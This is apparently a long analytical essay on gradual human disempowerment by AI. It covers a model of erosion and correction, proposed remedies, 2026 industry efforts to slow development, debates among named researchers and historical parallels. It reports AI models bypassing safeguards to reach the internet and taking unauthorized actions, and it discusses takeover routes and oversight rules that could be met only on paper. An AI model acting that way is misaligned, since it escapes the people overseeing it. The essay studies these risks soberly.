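Here *a* is a steady erosion of influence and *b* is the strength of people's efforts to correct it. In the model, correction needs both a visible loss (1 − h) and the power to act (h). It is therefore zero when people have lost nothing or everything, and strongest when they have lost half. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers below are illustrative. Time is in years.

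If b = 0.4 and a = 0.06, people who start with full influence lose some at first, because there is no loss yet to correct. As the loss grows, people respond more strongly, and their influence settles near 0.82. It would return to this level even after a shock that cut it to 0.5. But if it fell below about 0.18, people would have too little power to make up for the erosion, and their influence would keep falling to zero.

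Correction cannot exceed b/4, or 0.10 a year. If erosion is greater than this, influence falls to zero from any starting level. A small difference in erosion can therefore change the outcome. Influence settles at 0.66 when erosion is 0.09 a year but falls to zero when it is 0.11.

The decline at 0.11 takes about 40 years and is slowest in the middle. Influence falls by 0.11 in about the first year, but by only 0.01 a year when it reaches 0.5, two decades later. It stays between 0.6 and 0.4 for about 18 years. Anyone measuring it then could reasonably conclude that it was levelling off, just before it began to fall faster again.

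The table gives the latest time at which reducing the erosion would still work, if people start with full influence.

| Reduced erosion | Where influence then settles | Deadline if erosion was 0.11 | Deadline if erosion was 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.66 | 32.4 years | 5.5 years |
| 0.06 | 0.82 | 37.5 years | 6.7 years |
| 0.03 | 0.92 | 39.1 years | 7.4 years |

The slower decline supports Davidson's view. People have more than 30 years to act, and even a mild remedy would work for most of that time. In the faster decline, influence reaches zero in less than eight years, and after five and a half it is too late for the mild remedy to work. Waiting to understand the problem better would make sense if the decline were slow, but could be disastrous if it were fast.

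The model can also represent losses spreading from one system to another, by having erosion increase as influence falls. If erosion rises from 0.06 at full influence to 0.11 at none, influence settles at 0.77, only slightly lower than before. But the point of no return doubles from 0.18 to 0.36, so a smaller shock could push the society into permanent decline, even though it would look almost as healthy.

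Foresight has the opposite effect. If people respond as if they had already lost 0.2 more influence than they have, influence settles at 0.89 even with erosion of 0.11, which would otherwise have taken it to zero. This is the strongest form of Jedlička's case, because expecting a loss makes people respond in time, when the loss alone would not.

The threshold follows from the model's assumption that people's power to correct a loss shrinks along with their influence. But people with almost no formal influence have sometimes overthrown their rulers in revolutions. If they could still do so in a heavily automated society, there would be no point of no return. Much of Jedlička's disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is about whether revolutions could still succeed in such a society.

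### Would the proposed remedies survive competition?

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring and strengthening human influence, limiting the influence of AI, and working out how to align whole societal systems. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Mowshowitz agrees with their diagnosis but doubts that many of their proposals would hold up against competition.

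Measurement has the best chance of surviving because it adds little burden. A bank that reports how many loans its software approves without human review is at little disadvantage, although it may prefer to keep the figure private. Choosing what to measure is harder. Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do after finding that influence had fallen. In the model, better measurement would make people respond sooner but would not give them more power to act.

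One proposed limit on AI is a progressive tax on the revenue it generates. A tax that applies to every firm in a country doesn't favour one over another, but firms may move abroad or relabel their income. Mowshowitz points out that if most people end up working under the direction of AI, it will be hard to say which income is AI-generated. The tax would also shift more of the responsibility for protecting people to the state.

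Kulveit and colleagues would also require human oversight of important decisions and restrict AI systems' ownership of assets. These rules would be expensive to follow, and a country that dropped them might gain an advantage. They would also be easy to satisfy on paper. An AI system could pay someone to sign documents or hold property for it. A supervisor who does not understand a decision has little reason to delay it, especially if they could lose their job for doing so. Oversight that pays for itself would survive competition, but it is also the kind that least needs a rule.

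Cultural norms against overly autonomous AI face the same pressure and have less protection. A norm against letting software fire people might hold in a small town where everyone knows the employers, but in a large market it would hold only if customers found out which firms were breaking it and were willing to pay more elsewhere.

Proposals to strengthen human influence include faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and a requirement that people can understand what AI systems produce. That requirement would mean giving up more as AI improved, because the best legal argument or engineering design might be one nobody could follow. Mowshowitz expects people to try versions of most of these ideas and thinks they would help but not solve the central problem.

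Unlike the others in this group, one proposal makes people *more* competitive. An AI delegate would represent a person's interests in negotiations or politics, working as fast as the systems on the other side. A tenant's delegate could read a 200-page lease and bargain with the landlord's software. Nobody would have to force the tenant to use it. However, the tenant would depend on the delegate being loyal and on its developer not favouring landlords, and a landlord who could afford a better delegate would still have an advantage.

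The most ambitious proposal is research into what Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping human values and influence in a civilisation made up of people and machines. Achieving this would require changing what competition rewards. A carbon price does this on a small scale by letting cleaner firms undercut dirtier ones. If someone found an equivalent for human influence, competition would help to sustain that influence. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a positive vision of what ecosystem alignment should achieve.

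Apart from measurement and delegates, nearly all of these remedies require rivals to accept the same restrictions.

### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

During 2026, AI companies tested how much restraint their rivals would accept. They were mainly worried about misuse and losing control of AI systems rather than gradual disempowerment, but they faced the same coordination problem.

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI capabilities might soon advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. These employees had noticed a danger, but they did not think their companies could deal with it separately.

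By September both Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed some of their work after their models misbehaved. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet without permission. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes similar measures at Anthropic but adds that neither company was stopping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions.

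That month, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress so that efforts to prevent risks could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to work that included alignment.

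No incident had forced Anthropic to pause pretraining, so this is a real example of a company acting before a loss. The pause also meant losing time to close competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the top US developers are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than a year.

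The six-week delay probably bought very little time, though. In a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The group estimates that keeping to this throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei has suggested that a law should require a longer wait, perhaps 60–90 days at first. If that applied to every improvement from January 2027, the group expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about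 two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. These estimated delays are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

Even a five-month delay would not change the outcome in the model of erosion and correction, because it would postpone the decline without slowing it. A delay would help only if people used the time to strengthen their ability to respond, for instance by passing laws or negotiating with other countries.

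Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much more is possible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei also says that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism instead of arguing for it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for one.

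Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could prove they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, a critic quoted in the article, doubts that the company really wants to slow down. The six-week delay in November is some evidence that it does, but a delay of that length is also compatible with wanting to stay ahead.

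Rivals find it easier to agree on commitments that barely constrain them. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite local concerns, and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The accord may make AI systems safer, but it includes no commitment to slow down.

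Legislation could go further because it would bind companies that won't act voluntarily. Lotz reports that calls in Washington for new restrictions on AI were growing by the end of November, although the states had led on regulation until then. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei's proposals include mandatory testing, independent evaluators inside AI companies and a power to block models whose capabilities have advanced faster than their safety. On the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems may become and called for AI development to preserve "humanity's control over its own future".

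Under a national law of this kind, a company that slowed down would no longer fall behind domestic rivals, but the pressure from other countries would remain. The law would also mainly target dangerous models. A well-behaved AI system could take over a hospital's management or a company's strategy, doing exactly what its operator asked, and still pass all of Amodei's tests.

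## Must AI systems gain power for humans to lose it?

Suppose a country's public hospitals close one after another, although most citizens want them open. The AI systems that run the economy might have closed them to use the land and electricity for their own goals. A president and the owners of two AI companies might have decided that treating people who don't work wastes money. Or each region might have cut its health budget to lower taxes and keep its automated firms from moving to a neighboring region, without anyone deciding that the hospitals should close.

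Citizens have lost influence in all of these cases, but AI plays a different part in each. One way to tell them apart is to ask whose aims would have to change for the hospitals to stay open. If AI systems hold the power, their aims would have to change, so AI is an agent. If a few humans hold it, AI is their instrument, and giving it kinder aims would achieve little because they would retrain or replace it. If nobody is in control, no single change of mind would be enough, because a region that reopened its hospitals would lose its firms. AI is then a condition of the outcome, as cars were of suburban sprawl. It lets firms do without healthy workers, and competition for those firms keeps regions from funding hospitals.

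One outcome can also lead to another. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud thought humans would most likely lose power slowly, until much of the military is automated and people have little connection to the state. He thought a coup or some other fast seizure of power would probably follow. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, described a more peaceful route, in which AI systems that began as tools campaign for legal rights, win them, and can then own property and pursue their own goals.

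### Does AI's gain have to be people's loss?

Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain a great deal of power, and asks whether humans would then lose theirs. Bales shows that one argument for thinking they would uses "power" in two senses. The argument is that power is like territory, which one side can gain only when another loses it, so humans would lose power as AI systems gained it.

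When someone gains illegitimate power *over* people, those people lose power. But the usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about power *to* do things. Money, energy and computers help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. Several parties can gain this kind of power at once. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients can also do more than before. So the claim that humans will lose power if AI gains it needs further premises, and Bales examines two ways to supply them.

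AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering, for instance by switching the systems off. This would require the systems to be in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Weaker systems could not control people, while stronger ones might not need human workers or be threatened by human anger. AI may pass through this zone as it improves, or the zone may not exist, because any system able to control people may already be too capable to need to.

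Even inside the zone, force may not be the best method. Countries often get more from their neighbours by trading than by invading. People would fight back against an AI system that attacked them, using whatever AI they still controlled and perhaps allying with rival systems. Trade could also give AI systems power over people, as critics say it gives powerful countries power over weaker ones, but anyone who argues this has to explain how.

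Alternatively, AI systems might take things that people need, such as land and energy. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, since a system can take resources from people who are neither useful nor dangerous to it. However, a system has a reason to keep acquiring resources after it has enough for an ordinary task only if its goal is what Bales calls "broadly scoped". Bales's example is a program whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, in contrast to one whose goal is to advise on a single share purchase within the next minute.

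The three senses of disempowerment that Bales distinguishes therefore depend on different empirical claims.

| What humans suffer | What would have to be true of AI |
|---|---|
| Domination (illegitimate control) | AI systems benefit from human labour or have reason to fear people, and control them for the systems' own ends. The case is clearest if force works better than trade. |
| Incapacitation (no means to build a good life) | Some systems have goals so broad that they take the resources people need, or drive people to work as hard as possible. |
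| Disenfranchisement (no influence over civilisation) | Some systems have goals large and long-term enough to require control of civilisation's direction, and enough power to get it. |

All three also depend on the more basic claims that some AI systems will pursue goals and be much more capable than humans at many tasks, that people will hand them a good deal of power, and that developers will fail to give them goals that respect human flourishing.

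Mild disempowerment could happen even if only modest versions of these claims are true. For example, an AI system that hired people at good wages would have some power over them and might leave them better off. AI systems would need overwhelming capability and a practically unlimited appetite before they could take nearly everything. Even selfish systems might leave people the Earth if people had weapons destructive enough to make taking it too risky. Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly likely if the strongest assumptions about AI hold, but finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

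This is a good reason to doubt that an insatiable AI will take everything, but a weaker one to doubt gradual disempowerment. As Bales notes, many systems with modest needs could together strip people of resources. If nobody steers the process, no system needs a broad goal for it to happen. The argument does assume that competition is strong and that people cannot agree on limits, and Tom Davidson objects to these assumptions.

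### Is it a separate risk at all?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson supposes that AI systems do what their owners want. Most people might still lose power, since few own much capital and the state would no longer need them. Davidson accepts that this could happen without anyone plotting it. Officials and owners could let markets and culture take their course, and everyone else would gradually lose influence. Power would become extremely concentrated, with AI as the instrument.

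Davidson finds it much harder to see how the people at the top would lose power too. The dozens of people who control the leading states and AI companies would have to compete so fiercely that they gave away their own positions, despite warnings from truthful, superintelligent advisers and despite having only a few others to make a deal with. In the worst case, Davidson suggests, they could wait in a bunker while their AI delegates fought, then take control of whatever the delegates had won.

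Badly misaligned AI systems might seize power themselves, which would be an ordinary AI takeover. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive in the middle state, when AI neither seeks power nor serves people well. Davidson doubts that this state would last, because during the years of gradual decline people could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human. Fairly well-aligned systems would make better-aligned ones, which would then do better alignment research. The middle state could persist if people could not tell good alignment research from bad, or if companies knew how to build faithful AI but chose not to.

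Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration. He sees the idea as a useful way to look at those two risks rather than as an important risk of its own.

This is little comfort to anyone outside the elite. In an interview presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, points out that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed. A few people with vast AI workforces might bypass them completely. Duvenaud says in the 80,000 Hours interview that whoever had administrator access to a robot army could take over without convincing any soldiers.

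If Davidson is right, it matters a great deal who controls the AI. Protecting citizens would mean limiting what owners and officials can do with AI, as well as how far competition can push everyone.

### How everyone could lose anyway

Davidson's best case for the opposing view involves AI that is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. In this scenario, the systems that make their users most competitive also divert resources to worthless goals of their own.

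People find ways to excuse this. If an AI wants to spend part of the economy making paperclips, they say it isn't their place to judge. Some adopt successionism, the view that it is fine or even good for AI to replace humanity. Others say they don't care what happens in 20 years. When more truthful systems warn people, they treat the warnings as attacks on their status.

Each user can gain by adopting an AI that leaves users as a group with less. Suppose 100 families each control 0.9% of the world's resources, or 90% in total. A family that adopts a more aggressive AI gains 0.1 percentage points. The other families together lose 0.3 points, of which 0.2 go to the AI's own ends. Every family does better by adopting it, whatever the others do. Once all of them have adopted it, each controls 0.7%, or 70% in total.

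Davidson thinks the story is unlikely but accepts that it describes a distinct threat, with misaligned AI but no power-seeking.

A second version tries not to rely on misalignment at all. In this scenario, developers know how to make AI truthful, but truthful AI embarrasses them and their customers prefer flattery. Governments also want systems that make their motives look good. Eventually a company may deceive itself about what it sells, leaving even its owners without an honest system to consult. A few truth-seekers could train AI to look after their own share of the world's wealth, but if that share were less than 1%, they would lose any vote on how to use the rest.

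Davidson found these arguments more convincing than he had expected, but does not think the danger is large. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. Employees would have strong reasons to want honest answers, and companies could keep truthful models for internal use. Claude's users rated conversations that could distort their judgement more favourably than average, which supports part of the case for concern. But these ratings are weak evidence of whether heads of government would also prefer to hear that all is well when their own power is at stake.

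### The replies from the paper's authors

Jan Kulveit answered that the dispute depends on what "misalignment" means. If AI counts as aligned when it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without gross mistakes, Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen, and without leading to power concentration. If "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity would want after ideal reflection, he agrees that the danger would be gone. Davidson replied that even with alignment in the weaker sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

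Kulveit and Davidson also disagree about who runs large institutions. Kulveit rejects the idea that a few dozen people control a state or corporation, and thinks the person nominally in charge is often more like the institution's servant. If a government's AI systems were loyal to the state as a whole, officials would end up approving decisions they did not make. If the systems were loyal to the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both citizens and the state to resist that. Davidson asked why officials would not see their loss coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

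Kulveit is right that leaders have less freedom than their titles suggest. But much of the restraint on them today comes from other people, such as voters, judges and staff who can refuse orders. Obedient AI could remove many of those restraints, which would make a leader more powerful at home. This supports Davidson's expectation that power will concentrate, but leaders would still face pressure from rival states.

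Another co-author objected that Davidson had set too high a standard, since gradual disempowerment need only be plausible enough to deserve attention, not as likely as a coup or a takeover. Davidson changed the post in response. The co-author also described how leaders could knowingly give up power. A leader might accept a deal that brings a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI takes full control. If some leaders accept, others may have to do the same to keep up, even if they care about the long term.

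Davidson asked why these leaders wouldn't hand over to an AI that represented their interests, which would make the deal harmless. The co-author answered that people might knowingly build AI that seeks power, and that the safest systems may perform much worse than the others. In that case researchers would have solved alignment, but competition would prevent people from adopting the solution. This is a strong reply, but it partly supports Davidson's point, because the AI that people used would be misaligned.

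### Would good advice be enough?

Davidson's argument relies heavily on truthful advisers. Duvenaud agrees that they are the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons why they might not be enough. People may see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as many did before the First World War. Governments may also keep fully loyal AI for themselves and allow everyone else only a restricted version, because a system fully loyal to citizens could help them organise a very effective protest.

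In the discussion of Davidson's post, a co-author raised a simpler doubt by asking why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today. Davidson thought choosing bad advisers might matter more for some losses than for others. He thought an adviser would probably warn a leader that everyone was about to die, but might not make clear enough that the future would be much worse than it could have been.

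Duvenaud expects AI to eventually make agreements easier, for example by enforcing them in ways every side can inspect. But people's influence may decline in the meantime, and if they lose it before agreements become easier, machines may coordinate without them.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, considers a world in which every person has a loyal AI representative. He imagines that humans now have 60% of the world's capacity to pursue goals, and corporations and states have 20% each. Corporations and states would surely get AI representatives too, and could pay for more powerful ones. Today, someone who sues a large company faces other human minds, and can sometimes outsmart them. In future, that person might have a cheap model arguing against the most powerful one the company can buy.

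Citizens would be at a disadvantage even if their AI representatives were as capable as a company's systems. The company's systems can share everything they know and work towards a single goal, while the representatives of a million citizens would each have a different goal. Kulveit expects representatives to help, but thinks people would also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. He admits that nobody has a good theory of how AI systems of unequal ability would bargain, so the size of the disadvantage is unknown.

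Davidson could accept most of this. If companies outbargain individuals, the companies' human owners may benefit, which is power concentration again. To show that nobody would be in control, Kulveit must also claim that companies and states pursue goals that their own leaders and owners do not share.

### Is handing over control bad?

Davidson objects that the original paper treats handing decisions to AI as a loss in itself. He argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI might be better in every respect. It might also give people more control over the results, as a good lawyer gives a client more control over the outcome of a trial. Insisting that humans keep making the important decisions could then be like letting a ten-year-old make them. He thinks refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

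In a response to Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett argued that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. Aristocrats lost much of their relative power during the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regret it. But they lost it to other people, whose lives could go better as a result. The comparison supports a transfer of power to AI only if AI systems can also have lives that go well, or if they would use their power to benefit those who can.

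According to Bales, if a society of humans and AI systems already existed, it might be just for the AI systems to have most of the influence, provided they had moral status and far outnumbered people, but it would not follow that people should create such a society. Duvenaud warned that a family living comfortably on an acre of land might come to seem "criminally decadent" if the same resources could support millions of virtual beings. Wiblin replied that the Earth is a tiny part of the resources in space, so leaving it to people would give up very little. Duvenaud answered that this requires an authority able to make and keep such a promise, because otherwise the family's neighbors would still have a reason to take the acre.

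Separating revocable from permanent delegation makes much of the disagreement about handing over control easier to settle. As an invented example, suppose a country rates human government at 60 out of 100, government by well-aligned AI at 100 and government by badly aligned AI at 0. A permanent handover is worth the risk only if the chance of good alignment is above 60%. If the country could always notice a bad result and take back control, but the damage left it at 50, a chance above 20% would be enough. If it noticed only half of the bad results in time, the chance would need to be above about 47%. Someone could therefore welcome a trial and still oppose a permanent transfer.

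A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that corrigibility would solve gradual disempowerment. Corrigibility usually means an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. It would help, but people must also notice that something is wrong, have the authority to act, and have another way to get the work done. For example, a hospital that has dismissed its doctors can switch off its diagnostic software, but it then has no way to diagnose patients.

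Keeping enough doctors to take over again from AI costs money that a rival hospital can save. Competition can therefore leave people unable to take back work they have delegated, even if every AI system would stop when told to. Backup would cost less if a hospital could replace its AI system with one from another developer that did not have the same faults. Davidson, though optimistic, would want a human to be the ultimate owner of any company run by an AI unless there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned.

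### What do the probabilities refer to?

Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though researchers have solved alignment are about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If the chance of extreme power concentration were 20%, for example, the chance of all humans losing power in this way would be about 2%. His guess excludes scenarios in which AI is mildly misaligned, which he takes more seriously.

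The AI researcher Andrew Critch is far more pessimistic. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. In his scenario, industries would automate until they could sustain an economy without humans, and pollution, resource depletion or war would kill the remaining people by 2050. He expects most of the danger to arise between 2030 and 2040.

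| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | All humans lose power although alignment is solved | About a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a misalignment catastrophe |
| Critch | Extinction after people gradually cede control, by 2050 | 50% |
| Critch | Extinction after people lose control of an early AGI system, by 2050 | 35% |
| Duvenaud | Destruction of much of what humanity values, by 2100 | 70–80% |

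Critch's two figures do not overlap, so they add up to an 85% chance of extinction. If an early AGI system escapes control and then automates industry until everyone dies, Critch counts this under the 35%. By his estimates, humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding extinction by the early route, but in about 77% of those cases (50/65) it dies out gradually instead.

Some of the gap between these estimates comes from their definitions. Extinction is much narrower than losing power, since people could live comfortably for centuries without any influence. Critch doesn't assume that researchers have solved alignment, and Duvenaud's event could happen suddenly. But definitions cannot explain the whole gap. Extinction should be less likely than losing power, yet Critch gives gradual extinction even odds. Davidson finds it hard to believe that people would not see their own deaths coming and try hard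 to coordinate.

A commenter on Critch's post similarly argued that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power, so the main obstacle would be agreeing on where events were heading and which policies would help. The commenter added that AI could help with both, and that a gradual decline would leave years to use it. In reply to a related question, Critch says that humans must keep some economic or political power over machines to survive. He works in health care partly because human patients still have influence there as customers. Neither Critch's 50% nor Davidson's factor of ten comes from a model.

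## Did institutions and technologies disempower people before AI?

People were losing influence over large systems long before AI. In the 1880s, many American wheat farmers had only one railroad within reach and had to pay whatever it charged. The legislators who could have capped its rates often travelled free on its passes. The railroad needed grain to carry, but no single farmer could pressure it much by withholding a crop.

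Cases like this matter because Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's economies, states and cultures are "fairly aligned", meaning they broadly produce what people want. If older technologies and institutions had already taken much of people's influence, AI would be adding to a loss that began without it.

### Competition between states

A useful technology can make people worse off if it strengthens states that treat them badly. MacInnes and colleagues make this argument in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). Suppose armoured horsemen become the best troops available, and each costs as much as dozens of peasants earn. A ruler who taxes the peasants hard enough to pay for horsemen gets a stronger army, and neighbouring rulers must do the same or risk conquest. In a line that Kulveit and colleagues quote, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Eventually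 every state has horsemen, none is safer than before, and most people are poorer.

How mandatory it becomes depends on how reliably the stronger side wins. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), which also links horse-based warfare to the rise of monarchies, uses a formula for an attacker's chance of success:

F₁ᵃ / (F₁ᵃ + F₂ᵃ)

Here F₁ and F₂ are the strengths of the attacker and the defender, and a determines how much a difference in strength affects the outcome. If harsh taxation makes a state 50% stronger than a gentler neighbour, its attack succeeds 60% of the time when a is 1 and about 84% of the time when a is 4. The gentler state is therefore much less likely to survive when a is higher.

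The spread of farming is a plausible example. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them. But an acre of crops fed far more people than an acre of wild land, and grain was easy to store and tax, so rulers could use it to feed soldiers. People who preferred foraging could not hold good land for long against farmers who greatly outnumbered them.

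A technology can also increase inequality without any threat of conquest. *The rise of complex societies* (Corning, 2019) describes the Chumash of coastal southern California, who lived for more than 5,000 years in small bands with no permanent rulers. Between about AD 500 and 700, they invented a plank canoe that could carry a ton of cargo and travel up to 65 miles out to sea. Few people had the means to build one, and the owners came to dominate trade with the islands. By the time Europeans arrived, the Chumash had hereditary chiefs. Ownership of the canoes seems to explain this change better than pressure from rival societies does.

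Research on more recent states supports parts of the argument. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states and competition between states was therefore stronger. But *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* concludes that competition produces centralised states mainly where the system of states is dense, and tends to produce larger but looser empires elsewhere. It also suggests that leaders try to extract as much as they can from their subjects whether or not they face a foreign threat.

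Competition has sometimes helped ordinary people. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, links the success of territorial states to economic reforms such as common weights and measures, which also made it harder to cheat customers. These reforms went with a greater capacity to wage war. According to *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016), democracies with strong allies responded to military pressure after 1945 by cutting taxes in the short term and moving public money towards social spending, while autocracies with strong allies raised taxes.

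Whether a military technology disempowers ordinary people depends largely on how many of them are needed to win wars with it. The mass armies of the two world wars needed millions of healthy soldiers who could read orders and would not desert, so governments had a reason to look after them. Governments that relied on relatively few armoured horsemen had much less reason to look after peasants.

### Are corporations a kind of AI?

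A state can lose a war, but a corporation can lose its investors in an afternoon. Leggett, in *Feeding the Beast*, argues that a dangerous superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, may already exist in the form of the corporate economy. In this view, a computer does not have to be electronic. A market also turns inputs into outputs by following rules, with supply and demand as the inputs and an allocation of resources as the output. Leggett thinks that the following features make the corporate economy pursue profit above everything else:

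- **Limited liability.** Shareholders can lose only the money they put in. Most of them therefore care about a company's returns and little else.
- **Duty to shareholders.** The law requires managers to put shareholder value first, so anyone in the company who pushes other priorities risks losing their job.
- **Competition.** Companies with the highest returns attract more capital and expand, including those that are most ruthless about ignoring other outcomes.

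Corporations also have many of the legal rights of people, including, in the United States, the rights to political speech and to fund political activity. Leggett, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that corporations lack the conscience that restrains most people with such rights. Where regulation is weak, managers may even be legally obliged to harm the public if the harm benefits shareholders.

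The comparison with AI works well in one respect, because a corporation can keep pursuing a goal that none of its staff would choose. For example, the board can replace a chief executive who keeps an unprofitable factory open to save a town. Quiet Babylon's early essay *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* suggests that making money and making people better off were closely linked for many years, but never quite the same thing. AI researchers worry about the same kind of gap between what a system pursues and what people want from it.

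The comparison is weaker in other respects. Corporations are made of people, who can leak documents, go on strike or quietly ignore an instruction. Directors also have more freedom than Leggett allows. American courts usually defer to a board's business judgement, so a company can pay generous wages if it can give a commercial reason, such as keeping good staff. And corporations often work against one another, so it is misleading to call them a single machine with a single goal. Railroads, for example, lobbied for high freight rates, while the merchants who shipped goods lobbied for low ones.

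Leggett writes that the corporate economy assigns no value to human welfare or life except where they are necessary for a return on capital. So far, that exception has covered a great deal, because companies have needed people fit enough to work and rich enough to buy things. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this implicit alignment. Leggett's account therefore explains why companies might stop serving people once they no longer need them, but it is weaker support for the claim that corporations are already an existential threat.

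### Do American voters get what they want?

Voters are supposed to correct what companies and markets get wrong. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested how well voters do this. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy, then checked whether the government adopted each change within four years.

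For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support among people with middle incomes, whom they called average citizens, and among people at the 90th percentile of income, who represented economic elites. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups. They then estimated how strongly support from average citizens, elites and interest groups predicted a policy's adoption, first separately and then with the views of the other two held constant.

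| Whose support | Effect by itself | Effect with the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

An effect of 0.76 means that going from the lowest to the highest level of support raises the estimated chance of adoption by 76 percentage points. Average citizens seem influential in the first column because they usually agree with the affluent. Once the model accounts for that agreement, their own views make almost no difference. The government also tended to leave policy unchanged. Even when 80% of the public wanted a new policy, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time.

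Branham, Soroka and Wlezien replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that the rich and the middle class seldom disagree. Majorities of both took the same side on 89.6% of the questions, leaving 185 on which they differed. The rich got their way on 53% of these and the middle class on 47%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The government adopted about 19% of the policies that only the poor supported, compared with about 38% of those that only the rich or only the middle class supported.

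Peter Enns (2015) argued that even real differences of opinion between the middle class and the affluent may not affect policy. Suppose 70% of the middle class supports a higher minimum wage, 50% a new tariff and 30% a bank rescue, while support among the affluent is ten points lower for each. The two groups differ in how much they support each policy, but they rank the policies in the same order. A government that adopted the most popular policy would therefore choose the same one whichever group it followed. Enns found that policy in the Gilens data ended up about where it would have been if politicians had followed the middle class and ignored the affluent.

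Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical method tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens. When two groups' opinions are so similar, it is hard to separate their effects. The full model also explains only 7.4% of the variation in policy outcomes, so it leaves out most of what determines whether a policy passes. "The affluent rule America" is therefore a much stronger conclusion than the data can support.

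Critics of Gilens and Page show that policy matched middle-class opinion fairly well. Gilens and Page have a good answer to this. Citizens who get what they want because richer people want it too are benefiting from a coincidence, so the match does not establish that the middle class had influence, in the sense of being able to change what the government does.

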